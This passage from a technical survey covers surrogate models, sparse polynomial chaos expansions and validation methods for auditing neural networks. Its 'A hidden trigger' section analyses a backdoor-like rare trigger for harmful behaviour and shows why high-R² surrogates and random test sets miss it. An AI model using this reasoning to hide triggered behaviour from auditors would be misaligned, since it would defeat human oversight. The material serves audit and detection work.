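- Least angle regression also adds terms by their correlation with the residual, but it increases the coefficients gradually. It stops each increase when another candidate has become equally correlated with the residual, and then adds that candidate. A hybrid version refits the chosen terms by least squares.
- Subspace pursuit keeps a fixed number of terms, K. In each round it adds the K candidates most correlated with the residual, refits all 2K terms, and drops the K with the smallest coefficients, so it can undo an early mistake. Lüthen and colleagues proposed a variant that chooses K by leave-one-out error.
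- Bayesian compressive sensing treats each coefficient as a random quantity with mean zero and its own variance, and estimates the variances from the runs. Many of the estimates are zero, which removes the corresponding terms.
- SPGL1 minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, subject to a limit on the misfit.

Bayesian compressive sensing assumes that the difference between the expansion and the model is random Gaussian noise. Lüthen and colleagues point out that this is generally false for a deterministic model, because a missing term leaves a systematic pattern in the difference. The method still did well in their tests.

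### Choosing where to run the model

The simplest design samples the inputs for each run from the input distribution. Latin hypercube sampling spreads the samples more evenly. For N runs, it divides each input's distribution into N equally likely slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of different inputs at random.

Other designs take the candidate terms into account. Coherence-optimal sampling draws more runs where some candidate polynomial is large and gives those runs less weight in the regression, which lowers μ. For switches, this is the same as plain random sampling, because every candidate has the same squared value everywhere. D-optimal sampling chooses points from a large pool to make the determinant of ΨᵀΨ large, where Ψ holds the value of each polynomial at each run. This tends to reduce the variance of the estimated coefficients. With fewer runs than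 terms, the determinant is always zero, so Lüthen and colleagues used a matrix factorisation to choose the points.

These designs can place runs at very unlikely inputs. For two Gaussian inputs and a degree of 12, some points lie seven standard deviations from the mean. Lüthen and colleagues warn that an engineering model may be inaccurate or fail altogether that far out. A neural network would still return an output, but it could behave differently there than on the inputs the auditor cares about.

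### What the benchmark found

The table lists the test models. The caps that Lüthen and colleagues chose determine the number of candidate terms, which exceeds the largest number of runs for every model.

| Test model | Inputs | Candidate terms | Largest number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ishigami function | 3 | 680 | 200 |
| Undamped oscillator | 6 | 462 | 150 |
| Borehole water flow | 8 | 1,287 | 300 |
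| Damped oscillator | 8 | 1,287 | 400 |
| Wing weight | 10 | 1,001 | 300 |
| Truss | 10 | 1,001 | 300 |
| Morris function | 20 | 1,301 | 400 |
| Structural frame | 21 | 1,429 | 400 |
| Two-dimensional heat diffusion | 53 | 1,591 | 500 |
| One-dimensional diffusion | 62 | 2,140 | 500 |
| 100-input function | 100 | 5,351 | 1,400 |

For each model, Lüthen and colleagues tried five to seven numbers of runs and repeated each experiment 30 to 50 times with new runs. They measured the relative error, 1 − R², on fresh inputs. The next table shows which solver most often had the lowest error when all solvers used Latin hypercube sampling. "Few" and "many" refer to the lower and upper halves of the numbers of runs tried for each model.

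| Inputs | Runs | Most frequent winner | Had the lowest error | Within 2 times the lowest | Within 10 times the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | Few | Bayesian compressive sensing | 31% | 72% | 87% |
| 10 or fewer | Many | Subspace pursuit (leave-one-out) | 42% | 73% | 99% |
| 20 or more | Few | Bayesian compressive sensing | 45% | 96% | 100% |
| 20 or more | Many | Bayesian compressive sensing | 53% | 97% | 100% |

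The choice of solver and sampling scheme changed the error by up to several orders of magnitude, mostly for models with few inputs. Least angle regression and SPGL1 usually did worse than the leading solvers. Orthogonal matching pursuit was seldom far from the best result, but often not very close to it. With few inputs and many runs, subspace pursuit combined with coherence-optimal sampling was the most accurate. With 20 or more inputs, no more elaborate scheme beat Latin hypercube sampling, and plain random sampling was almost as good.

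The ranking of solvers reversed on the damped oscillator and the Morris function, where least angle regression and SPGL1 were among the best. But no solver got the relative error much below 0.1 on either model, so R² was at most about 0.9. For the Morris function, part of the reason may be that the candidate set left out products of three and four inputs, which the standard version of the function contains.

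Lüthen and colleagues deliberately used few model runs, but an auditor may be able to query a small network a million times. In several of their tests, adding runs stopped reducing the error because the candidate set lacked terms needed to approximate the model. When many queries are possible, the choice of candidate terms may therefore matter more than the choice of solver.

### Letting the candidate set grow

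Analysts rarely know the right cap in advance. If it is too low, the expansion lacks important terms, and if it is too high, the superfluous candidates make the important ones harder to find. Basis-adaptive methods try several candidate sets and compare them by estimated error. The simplest version raises the total degree:

1. Take all terms up to a low total degree, such as 1.
2. Fit a sparse expansion to the runs.
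3. Estimate its error on unseen inputs by cross-validation.
4. Raise the degree by one and refit, using the same runs.
5. Stop when the estimated error no longer improves, and keep the expansion with the lowest estimate.

For the earlier example 1 + 2a + b + 3ab with uniform inputs, R² would be about 0.625 in the first round and 1 in the second. The third round would not improve R², so the loop would stop.

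The loop can also stop too early. If the output is the product ab, an expansion of degree 1 is no better than a constant, and an analyst who stops at the first round without progress never tries the interaction. Continuing for a few more rounds is safer.

Other methods use the current expansion to decide which candidates to add. They often start from a constant and add terms that are one step more complex than those already found useful, for example by raising one power by one. This keeps the candidate set small even with many inputs, but it can miss an interaction between inputs that have no effect on their own. This matters in an audit because a network may behave badly only when two conditions that are harmless separately occur together.

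Lüthen, Marelli and Sudret (2020) compared three adaptive schemes in *Automatic selection of basis-adaptive sparse polynomial chaos expansions for engineering applications*. The choice of scheme and solver changed performance by more than a factor of ten, and no combination was best in every case. They therefore proposed running several combinations and keeping the result with the lowest cross-validation error. This came close to the best available accuracy and was much less likely to fail badly than a fixed combination.

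Such an adaptive procedure may choose the wrong candidate set if its error estimates are unreliable. In the 2021 benchmark, the error estimates from orthogonal matching pursuit and Bayesian compressive sensing, two of the best solvers, tended to be too low.

### Reducing the inputs with active subspaces

When a model has thousands of inputs, even a list of all pairs of inputs is too long. An analyst can instead look for a few combinations of inputs that explain most of the variation in the output, and build the expansion in those. The active subspace method finds such combinations from the model's gradient ∇f, the vector of slopes of the output with respect to each input.

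Let v be a direction in the input space, scaled to length 1. The slope of f along v is vᵀ∇f, and its average square is

E[(vᵀ∇f)²] = vᵀCv, where C = E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

C is a matrix with one row and one column per input, and each entry is the average product of two slopes. To find the direction along which the output changes most, maximise vᵀCv subject to vᵀv = 1. Setting the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero gives

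Cv = λv.

The best direction is therefore an eigenvector of C, and the average squared slope along it is the eigenvalue λ. Repeating the search among perpendicular directions gives the other eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue. The r directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace.

The analyst then replaces the d inputs with r new variables, each a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights given by an eigenvector. The best possible surrogate in these variables is the average of f over the discarded directions. A result known as the Poincaré inequality bounds its mean squared error by a constant times

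λ_{r+1} + … + λ_d,

the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. The constant depends on the input distribution. If the discarded eigenvalues are all zero, nothing is lost.

For 1 + 2a + b + 3ab with uniform inputs, the slopes are 2 + 3b and 1 + 3a. The rows of C are (7, 2) and (2, 4), and its eigenvalues are 8 and 3. The output changes most along the direction (2, 1)/√5, but the second eigenvalue is too large to ignore, so no single linear combination of a and b can replace both inputs. Without the interaction, the eigenvalues would be 5 and 0, and 2a + b alone would determine the output.

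Principal component analysis, a more familiar way to reduce the number of inputs, finds the directions in which the inputs vary most, without using the output. It can therefore discard the only direction that affects the output, for example if the output is the difference between two inputs that nearly always rise and fall together.

Active subspaces have two drawbacks for an auditor. The method needs gradients, which are easy to compute with access to the weights, but an auditor who can only query the network needs about one query per input variable to estimate each gradient. The resulting expansion also uses mixtures of the inputs as its variables, so its coefficients no longer directly give the Sobol indices of the original inputs.

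### An early application to image networks

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, combined active subspaces and polynomial chaos to make image classifiers smaller. They cut a trained network at an intermediate layer, kept the layers before the cut, and replaced the rest with a polynomial chaos expansion. The expansion took as input the thousands of numbers produced by the last retained layer.

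"Active Subspace of Neural Networks: Structural Analysis and Universal Attacks" computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to a layer's outputs and finds that a few directions dominate. In four layers of VGG-19, a 19-layer network, each with 8,192 or 16,384 outputs, between 36 and 105 directions cover 95% of the sum of the eigenvalues of the gradient's second-moment matrix. To compress networks, the paper keeps 50 directions and replaces the later layers with a polynomial chaos expansion of degree 2, which has 1,326 terms for each output. The whole network, including the expansion, is then retrained.

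The table gives results for the earliest reported cut for each network and dataset. CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes.

| Network | Images | Original accuracy | Accuracy with expansion | Reduction in storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 93.28% | 91.46% | 14.4 times |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 89.56% | 2.4 times |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | 71.90% | 70.77% | 7.5 times |
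| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-100 | 71.94% | 63.01% | 2.1 times |

Cutting VGG-19 two layers later on CIFAR-10 preserved full accuracy and reduced storage by a factor of 7.8. ResNet-110 was harder to compress because its eigenvalues declined more slowly. Cui and colleagues suggest that its skip connections cause this, since they add each block's input to its output and so carry every direction forward.

The accuracy before retraining is a better guide to how well the expansion imitated the original layers. For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, it was 4.4 percentage points below the original network's accuracy with the earlier cut and 0.63 points below with the later one. This is still weak evidence of a good surrogate, because the predicted label can stay the same even when the scores differ considerably from the original's. The late layers also added little to the classification, since accuracy was still fairly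 high when Cui and colleagues replaced them with a simple logistic regression.

The same study used active subspaces to attack networks, which is closer to an audit. Cui and colleagues looked for a single pattern that changes the labels of many images when added to all of them. They stepped along the direction in which the loss changes most, recomputed the direction, and repeated. On CIFAR-10, the pattern changed VGG-19's label for 74.9% of test images. An earlier attack method, which they limited to ten iterations, reached 59.9% with a pattern of the same size, and random noise reached 17.0%. Each pattern made for one of five networks also changed between 54% and 88% of the labels in the other four.

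Later research mostly used neural networks to build better expansions, rather than using expansions to study neural networks. Exenberger and colleagues review networks that learn the coefficients, networks that learn the basis functions, and expansions built on a small set of variables that a network extracts from the inputs. They note that these approaches scale better but lose the exact formulas for means, variances and Sobol indices. Two more recent methods try to keep those formulas, but their published tests are on physical simulators and standard test functions, not on trained classifiers or language models.

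### Deep polynomial chaos

The product (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₂₀) has 20 factors, but multiplying it out gives 1,048,576 terms. Deep PCE, which Exenberger and colleagues released in 2025 and presented at AISTATS 2026, compresses expansions in a similar way. It divides the inputs at random into small groups and builds several ordinary expansions for each group. It then multiplies expansions from different groups, takes weighted sums of the products, and repeats both steps until all the inputs are included. Multiplying everything out would give an ordinary expansion with an enormous number of terms, whose coefficients all depend on a much smaller set of weights. Deep PCE differs from the low-rank surrogates described earlier in that it stacks several layers of products instead of using one.

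The factors of each product share no inputs, so if the inputs are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages. An analyst can therefore find the mean output by keeping only the constant term of each small expansion and evaluating the structure once. Similar calculations give the surrogate's exact variances and Sobol indices.

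However, least squares no longer gives the weights directly, so Exenberger and colleagues trained them by gradient descent, as for a neural network. Products of many factors can become extremely large or small, which makes training unstable, so the researchers trained several models and discarded those that failed.

The first test used the Bratley function with 100 to 2,000 inputs and 10,000 runs. An expansion with hyperbolic truncation failed at 250 inputs, and an adaptive sparse expansion worked up to 750. Deep PCE worked at every size and was more accurate than the sparse expansions. However, the usual Bratley function is an alternating sum of x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on, with inputs between 0 and 1. Its first few inputs account for nearly all of the variance, so the 2,000-input problem is easier than one might expect from its size.

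On another standard function with 100 inputs, deep PCE estimated the Sobol indices more accurately than the classical expansions did. The estimate took less than a second, while Monte Carlo estimation with an ordinary neural network took hours and was less accurate.

The physical tests simulated flow through a porous material and steady-state diffusion, each with 4,096 inputs and 8,000 training runs. The table shows the relative mean squared errors.

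| Surrogate | Porous flow | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Deep PCE | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.003 | 0.0002 |
| UNet (a network designed for images) | about 0.00007 | about 0.00007 |

Deep PCE's error was twice as large as the ordinary network's in one simulation and thirty times as large in the other, though Exenberger and colleagues call the two methods comparable. They could not compute Sobol indices directly because the inputs in both simulations were correlated, as pixels in photographs are.

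### Structured neural chaos

*Structured Neural Chaos* (Corona Guevara and Hu, July 2026) presents a method for models whose output is a whole curve or field, such as the deflection at every point of a beam. The method keeps only the mean, the effects of single inputs, and the interactions between pairs of inputs. Each effect is a sum of a few products of two factors, one that depends on position or time and one that depends on the uncertain inputs.

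The method subtracts the mean and works through the inputs and pairs in turn. For each one, it looks for the product that best explains the residual by alternately fixing one factor and solving for the other. After each update, it projects the factor for the uncertain inputs onto polynomials of degree 3 or less that belong to that input or pair alone. This keeps the effects orthogonal, so Sobol indices again follow from squaring and adding. The method keeps the product only if it removes a large enough share of the residual, though in the tests it always kept one product for each single input. Finally, it trains neural networks to reproduce the factors.

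Because of the projection, the networks for the uncertain inputs are trained on values of cubic polynomials in one or two variables. For those inputs, the method therefore closely resembles a sparse polynomial chaos expansion whose terms have at most two variables and degree at most 3. Most of the flexibility the neural networks add is in position and time.

Corona Guevara and Hu tested it on five differential equations:

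| Problem | Uncertain inputs | Training runs | Terms | Error in output | Error in total Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ordinary equation | 2 | 512 | 5 | 3.0% | 0.16% |
| Bending beam | 7 | 4,096 | 24 | 0.15% | 0.06% |
| Nonlinear heat conduction | 13 | 8,192 | 94 | 0.14% | 0.68% |
| Advection and diffusion | 6 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.08% | 0.11% |
| Burgers' equation | 6 | 8,192 | 22 | 0.03% | 0.27% |

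The output errors are not squared and are relative to the output's overall size, including its mean, so they are not directly comparable with the errors for deep PCE or with 1 − R². If an output has a large mean and varies little, a small relative error can still correspond to a large share of the variance.

The problems have at most 13 uncertain inputs, far fewer than the deep PCE problems, and the restriction to pairs would hide any higher-order interaction. Corona Guevara and Hu also show that dropping too many terms can distort the Sobol indices. When they raised the threshold for keeping a product in the beam problem from 1% to 10% of the residual, the surrogate lost part of the variance. The Sobol indices of the most influential input were then too high, because they were calculated as shares of a total that was too small.

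## How surrogates are validated, and why rare failures escape them

Before relying on a surrogate's Sobol indices or failure probabilities, an analyst has to measure how accurate the surrogate is. The error on the runs used for fitting is a poor measure of this. Schöbi and colleagues point out that an expansion with as many terms as runs can pass exactly through every run. Its error on those runs is then zero, however badly it predicts new ones.

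### Test sets and leave-one-out errors

The most direct check is to compute R² on an independent test set drawn from the input distribution. According to *On optimal experimental designs for Sparse Polynomial Chaos Expansions* (2017), a stable estimate typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 test runs. An auditor of a small network can often run that many.

When runs are expensive, the analyst can use the same runs for fitting and testing through cross-validation, which sets aside some of the runs, fits the surrogate to the rest, predicts the ones set aside, and repeats this for other subsets. Leave-one-out validation sets aside a single run each time. With n runs this seems to require n separate fits, but for least squares one fit is enough. The error at run i, had the analyst left it out, is

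eᵢ / (1 − hᵢ),

where eᵢ is the ordinary residual at that run and hᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of Ψ(ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹Ψᵀ. This entry, the run's leverage, measures how strongly the run pulls the formula towards itself. If the leverage is close to 1, the formula passes near the run whatever its output, so a small residual there is no evidence of a good fit, and the division enlarges it accordingly. The leverages add up to the number of terms, P, so they average P/n. With 50 terms and 100 runs the average is 0.5, and a typical left-out error is twice the residual.

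The mean square of the left-out errors, divided by the variance of the outputs, estimates 1 − R². Konakli and Sudret note that this estimate tends to be too optimistic, and they multiply it by a correction for small samples,

T = (1 + tr((ΨᵀΨ)⁻¹)) / (1 − P/n),

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the runs are well spread, ΨᵀΨ is close to n times the identity matrix, and T is about (n + P)/(n − P). That is 3 for 50 terms and 100 runs, but only 1.02 for 50 terms and 5,000 runs.

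Leave-one-out validation cannot detect errors at inputs unlike any of the runs. In the earlier example with three switches, the wrong formula ab − 2 − 2ac fitted all six of the auditor's runs perfectly. Its leave-one-out error is also zero, because any five of the six runs determine its three coefficients. But over all eight combinations its R² is −0.23, which is worse than always predicting the mean. A random test set would soon reveal the error, because the two combinations the auditor had not run make up a quarter of the distribution.

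### When the same error also selects the terms

Sparse methods use the leave-one-out error to decide which terms to keep, and as a result it underestimates the error on new inputs. Suppose an output is unrelated to any of 5,351 candidate terms, and the analyst has 100 runs. By chance, the candidate most correlated with the output will account for roughly 14% of its variance on those runs, even though it has no predictive value on new inputs. The leave-one-out formula lowers that figure by only a few percentage points, because it treats the term as if the analyst had chosen it in advance.

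Lüthen and colleagues explain that the shortcut matches the true leave-one-out error only if the solver would choose the same terms whichever run is left out. Every further choice based on the same error, such as the degree or the solver, can make the estimate more optimistic. When they compared ways to choose among finished expansions, the error estimate that had already guided the construction did slightly worse than estimates recomputed on the final terms. They suggest selection bias as one reason, although the estimates from different solvers may also not have been comparable.

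Double cross-validation avoids the problem by setting runs aside in an outer loop and repeating the whole selection on the remaining runs in an inner loop. In their survey, Lüthen and colleagues recommend it over reusing the error from selecting the solver's settings. If more queries are easy to run, the auditor can instead draw a new test set after making every choice, and use it once.

### Checking the coverage of intervals

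R² summarizes a surrogate's accuracy over the whole input distribution in one number, but an auditor may want an interval around each prediction. The auditor can check such intervals by measuring coverage, the share of fresh inputs for which the interval contains the true output. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (Hatstatt, Zhu and Sudret, 2026) compared several ways of building these intervals.

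The bootstrap, a common choice, resamples the runs with replacement, refits the expansion many times, and takes the range of its predictions. Conformal prediction uses the surrogate's errors on runs left out of the fit. In its simplest form, the analyst sets aside 99 runs, sorts the absolute errors on them, and uses the 90th smallest as the margin on either side of every prediction. If a new input comes from the same distribution as those runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the interval contains the true output at least 90% of the time. This holds even for a bad surrogate, though its intervals will be wide.

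Setting runs aside is wasteful when they are scarce, so Hatstatt and colleagues focused on two versions that use every run for fitting. The first, full conformal prediction, adds the new input to the data with a trial output, refits the surrogate, and keeps the trial outputs whose errors are similar to those of the other runs. The second, jackknife+, combines the predictions of all the leave-one-out surrogates with their left-out errors. It has a weaker guarantee, because intervals meant to cover 90% of outputs are only guaranteed to cover at least 80% on average, although in practice they usually cover close to 90%.

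On two standard test functions with 200 runs each, both conformal methods reached their target coverage and the bootstrap fell well short. The bootstrap measures how much the surrogate changes when the runs change. If every refitted expansion lacks the same important term, they all share the resulting error, and the bootstrap interval does not account for it.

With 40 runs, Hatstatt and colleagues chose about 20 terms and kept them fixed during all the refits, which caused the coverage of full conformal prediction to drop well below its target. Choosing the terms again in each refit restored the coverage.

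Even a valid coverage guarantee holds only on average over inputs. Intervals with 90% coverage may miss the true value for every input in a region that makes up a tenth of the distribution, as long as they contain it everywhere else.

### Every score belongs to an input distribution

A change in the input distribution can turn a good surrogate into a bad one, even if neither the surrogate nor the audited model changes. The table shows this for the earlier model 1 + 2a + b + 3ab and the surrogate 1 + 2a + b, which omits the interaction.

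| Distribution of a and b | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|
| Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.994 |
| Uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.625 |
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 0.357 |

An auditor who tested only mild inputs would find that the surrogate fits almost perfectly. Test sets, leave-one-out errors and coverage checks share this limitation because each averages over inputs from one distribution.

A good R² also does not determine how accurate the Sobol indices are. Panin, in *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels*, notes that their accuracy depends in a complicated way on the surrogate's structure and quality. But if an expansion's coefficients are exact and its only error is omitting some terms, no Sobol index S(u) is wrong by more than 1 − R². In that case, an R² of 0.999 means every index is within 0.001 of its true value. This is enough to rank the main influences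 on a network, but the surrogate could entirely miss an interaction whose true index is 0.001.

### A hidden trigger

Such an interaction can still matter a great deal. Suppose a network has ten independent inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and part of its output is 1 when all ten equal +1 and 0 otherwise. This trigger could represent a harmful action that the network takes only when ten conditions hold together. It is a product of ten factors,

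t = (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 · … · (1 + x₁₀)/2.

Multiplying it out gives 1,024 orthonormal terms, one for each subset of the inputs, with the empty subset giving the constant. Every coefficient is 1/1,024. The mean is therefore 1/1,024, and the variance is 1,023/1,024², or about 0.00098, divided equally among the 1,023 nonconstant terms. Ten of these terms contain a single input and 45 contain a pair, so a degree-2 expansion captures 55/1,023 of the trigger's variance, about 5.4%.

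| Highest order kept | Terms, including the constant | Share of the trigger's variance | Predicted value when all inputs are +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 2 | 56 | 5.4% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 176 | 17.1% | 0.17 |
| 5 | 638 | 62.3% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 1 |

Sparse regression does not help, because all the coefficients are equally small and no short list of terms approximates the trigger well. Adaptive methods are also likely to miss the trigger, since each input on its own accounts for less than a thousandth of its variance.

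Now suppose the rest of the output depends on other inputs and has variance 1. A surrogate that reproduces this part exactly and misses the trigger entirely has an R² of

1 − 0.00098/1.00098 ≈ 0.999.

A test set of 10,000 random inputs would contain about ten that set off the trigger, and the surrogate would be wrong by one standard deviation on each of them. The average error hides these inputs, but a list of the largest errors would reveal them, so an auditor should always check that list.

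With twenty conditions instead of ten, the trigger fires once in 1,048,576 inputs. A test set of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing even one case, and the auditor would need about 3.1 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing one. Auditors can still test a method against such behaviour if someone plants it, as in the blinded audit of clinical models discussed later.

The trigger's frequency also depends on the input distribution. If each of the ten inputs is independently +1 with probability 0.9, all ten are +1 in 35% of cases. Someone who knows the trigger can produce it every time.

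### From surrogate error to failure probability

Even without a hidden trigger, a surrogate with a tiny average error can give a badly wrong failure probability. In *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, Li and Xiu (2010) define failure as a negative value of a margin g and construct examples in which improving the surrogate never corrects the estimate.

In the simplest example, the true margin is 0 for every input, so the system never fails. A surrogate that always returns −1/N gets arbitrarily close to the true margin as N grows, but it gives a failure probability of 1 for every N. In another example, the input is uniform on [−1, 1], and the margin is −1 for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so the true failure probability is 1/2. A Legendre expansion of this margin converges in mean square as its degree rises, but it keeps oscillating around 0 for positive inputs.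 It is below zero for about half of them, so the estimated failure probability stays near 3/4.

Both examples are extreme, because the true margin lies exactly on the threshold for half or more of the inputs. If the margin crosses zero at a steep slope, few inputs lie close enough to the threshold for a small surrogate error to change the margin's sign. But when failures are rare, even a few misclassified inputs can be a large number relative to the total number of failures.

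Direct Monte Carlo simulation avoids surrogate error, but Li and Xiu cite a rule of thumb that it should produce at least ten failures. For a failure probability of one in a million, that takes about ten million runs. Their hybrid method keeps most of the surrogate's savings and returns to the real model near the threshold:

1. Fit a surrogate s to the margin g, and choose a positive number c.
2. Draw a large number of random inputs and evaluate s on each.
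3. Count an input as a failure if s is below −c, and as safe if s is above c.
4. For every other input, run the real model and use the sign of g.

The method can misclassify an input only if the surrogate is wrong there by more than c. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often this happens:

P(|g − s| > c) ≤ E[(g − s)²]/c².

Making c larger than the surrogate's root-mean-square error divided by √ε is therefore enough to keep the error in the failure probability below ε, apart from the sampling error from using a finite number of inputs. This holds for any surrogate with a finite mean squared error. A poor surrogate only widens the band around the threshold, so more inputs need a real run.

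The band can become very wide for rare failures. The surrogate that missed the ten-input trigger has a mean squared error of 1/1,024. To guarantee an error below 1/1,024 in the failure probability, c must exceed 1, the full height of the trigger. To guarantee an error below one in a million, c must be about 31 standard deviations of the rest of the output, so nearly every input would need a real run. The bound is often pessimistic, but an auditor who knows only the surrogate's R² cannot safely use a narrower band.

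Analysts rarely know the surrogate's error well enough to choose c, so Li and Xiu also propose an iterative version. It starts with the surrogate's estimate, then runs the real model on the sampled inputs in batches, beginning with those whose surrogate outputs are closest to the threshold, and updates the estimate after each batch. In their tests, each batch had 100 inputs, and the procedure stopped when a batch left the estimate unchanged. The table shows the results for a simple decay equation with one Gaussian input. The reference failure probability, computed by running the real model on the same million samples, was 0.00356.

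| Degree of the expansion | Real runs used | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 428,900 | 0.0057 |
| 3 | 28,700 | 0.0007 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0.0025 |
| 7 | 6,000 | 0.0005 |
| 9 | 600 | 0.0006 |
| 11 | 300 | 0 |

With a good surrogate, 300 real runs gave the same answer as a million. But with a degree-5 expansion, the procedure stopped after 1,000 runs with an error of 70% of the true probability. The surrogate's remaining mistakes were further from its threshold, in batches the procedure never reached. On a cell-signalling model with six inputs and a failure probability of 0.040, the procedure needed 3,600 real runs with a degree-3 expansion, and its estimate was off by 0.000006.

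Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation*, try to reduce the number of real runs further. They note that a wide band requires many real runs and that the iterative version can come to resemble plain Monte Carlo. Their method fits additional polynomial chaos expansions inside the band and places the real runs where they most improve those local fits. But the first surrogate still determines where the search for the threshold begins. If it predicts that a failure region is safe by a wide margin, as it would with a strong hidden trigger, refinement near the predicted threshold is unlikely to find the region. Auditors with access to the network's weights can instead compute tail estimates from them, as a later section describes.

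### When the surrogate chooses the inputs

Validation on random inputs also becomes unreliable when someone uses the surrogate to pick inputs. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, studied this in the search for good designs, where candidates are easy to list but expensive to test. A surrogate predicts how good each candidate in a random pool of N is, and the searcher takes the one with the highest prediction, which Ma and Zhao call the champion.

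One study compared two error rates. The audited rate is the share of randomly chosen candidates that the surrogate overrates by more than a set tolerance. The deployed failure rate is the probability that the surrogate overrates, by more than the same tolerance, the candidate it rates highest in a pool. In one task, the candidates were 576 ways to configure a classifier for breast-cancer data, and the true value of each came from training the classifier. The tolerance was 5% of the range of true values. Two surrogates, both built with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), had audited rates of 0.247 and 0.252, but with pools of 1,000 their deployed failure rates were 0 and 1.

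The split can be this extreme because the champion always comes from the top of the surrogate's ranking. A pool of 1,000 configurations, drawn at random with replacement, contained the surrogate's top-ranked configuration about 82% of the time and otherwise contained one of the next few, so the deployed rate depended on a handful of configurations. One surrogate was accurate on its top-ranked configurations while the other overestimated them, even though both made errors about equally often on the rest.

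The effect can occur even if a surrogate has no systematic bias. Suppose all candidates are equally good and the prediction errors are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The top-ranked of 1,000 candidates is then the one with the most favorable error, and the surrogate overrates it by about 3.2σ on average. Ma and Zhao prove that for unbiased errors with similarly thin tails, this average overestimate cannot exceed 2σ√(ln N) for N candidates, which is 5.3σ for 1,000.

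Selection can also make a surrogate safer than its audited rate suggests. Some random forests and nearest-neighbour predictors overrated up to 33% of random candidates, but their deployed failure rates fell to zero as the pools grew. In another task, ten ridge surrogates from the same recipe had audited rates between 28% and 33%. Four reached deployed failure rates near 100%, five stayed below 1%, and one settled at 13%. The auditor therefore has to test each fitted surrogate separately.

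Ma and Zhao's remedy is to audit the selection itself. The auditor draws a pool of candidates, directly tests the one the surrogate picks, and repeats this with new pools. If about 300 picks in a row pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that the deployed failure rate is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An audit of random candidates would need far more tests, because guaranteeing the same rate for pools of 100 would require showing that the surrogate overrates at most one candidate in 10,000. The result applies only to that surrogate and that source of candidates, so retraining the surrogate or changing the source requires a new audit.

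The same problem affects conformal guarantees. Ma and Zhao used 120 real tests to set a lower limit on the true value that was meant to fail at most 20% of the time. When they calibrated the limit on random candidates, it stayed within this rate for new random candidates but failed for up to 99% of champions. When they calibrated it on champions, it failed for at most 15% of them.

They also compared diagnostics across 432 surrogates. A statistic measured on champions had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with the quality lost by relying on the surrogate's choice, while the correlation for R² was as low as 0.33. Part of this advantage is built in, because the champion statistic is computed by simulating the deployment it is meant to predict. With a realistic budget of 120 rounds, its correlation was 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than R²'s in every setting.

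An auditor makes the same kind of selection when using a surrogate to search for a network's worst behaviour or for the configuration that looks safest. The surrogate can help choose which inputs to test, but the auditor has to run the real network on them before drawing a conclusion.

### Active testing of language models

A surrogate can also choose test cases without biasing the final estimate if the auditor corrects for how it chose them, as in active testing. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the common case where an auditor has thousands of test inputs, can get correct labels for only a few hundred, and wants to estimate the model's average loss over all of them.

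The surrogate here is another language model, which estimates the probability of each possible label. The auditor uses these estimates to compute the audited model's expected loss on each input, then samples inputs with probability proportional to that loss. A plain average of the results would be too pessimistic because the sample contains too many hard cases, so the auditor gives less weight to results from inputs that were more likely to be chosen. If there are N inputs and the auditor can draw the same one more than once, the weight for an input with probability q is 1/(Nq). Berrada and colleagues sample without repeats, which requires a more complicated weight based on the same principle.

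Suppose a model fails on 10 of 1,000 inputs, and the auditor can check 50. With uniform sampling, the estimated failure rate has a standard error of 0.014, larger than the true rate of 0.01, and about 60% of such samples contain no failures. Suppose a surrogate then marks 20 inputs as suspicious, including all 10 failures, and the auditor gives those 20 half of the total sampling probability. Each suspicious input then has a probability of 0.025 per draw and a weight of 0.04. On average, a quarter of the draws are failures, so the expected estimate is 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and the standard error is about 0.0024.

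The estimate remains correct on average even if the surrogate is wrong, provided every input has some chance of selection. But the surrogate's errors can make the estimate's spread much larger. If one of the ten failures is outside the suspicious group, the standard error rises to about 0.0067. If all ten are outside, 77% of samples contain no failure, which is worse than uniform sampling.

Berrada and colleagues tested the method on text classification, mainly with the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. To limit computation, they gave the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retrained it. The smaller model worked well as a surrogate for the larger one. In one experiment, choosing inputs by the surrogate's own uncertainty also worked, so they did not have to run the audited model on the whole pool first.

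Across four datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, the median reduction in squared error compared with random sampling was 32%. Reductions of 25% to 50% were typical, and the largest was 80%. Because the squared error of random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, random sampling would need about 47% more labels to match a 32% reduction, and five times as many to match an 80% reduction.

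An alternative method computes the average loss from the surrogate's predicted labels instead of weighting real ones. With these low-compute surrogates, it was much less accurate in most of the tests.

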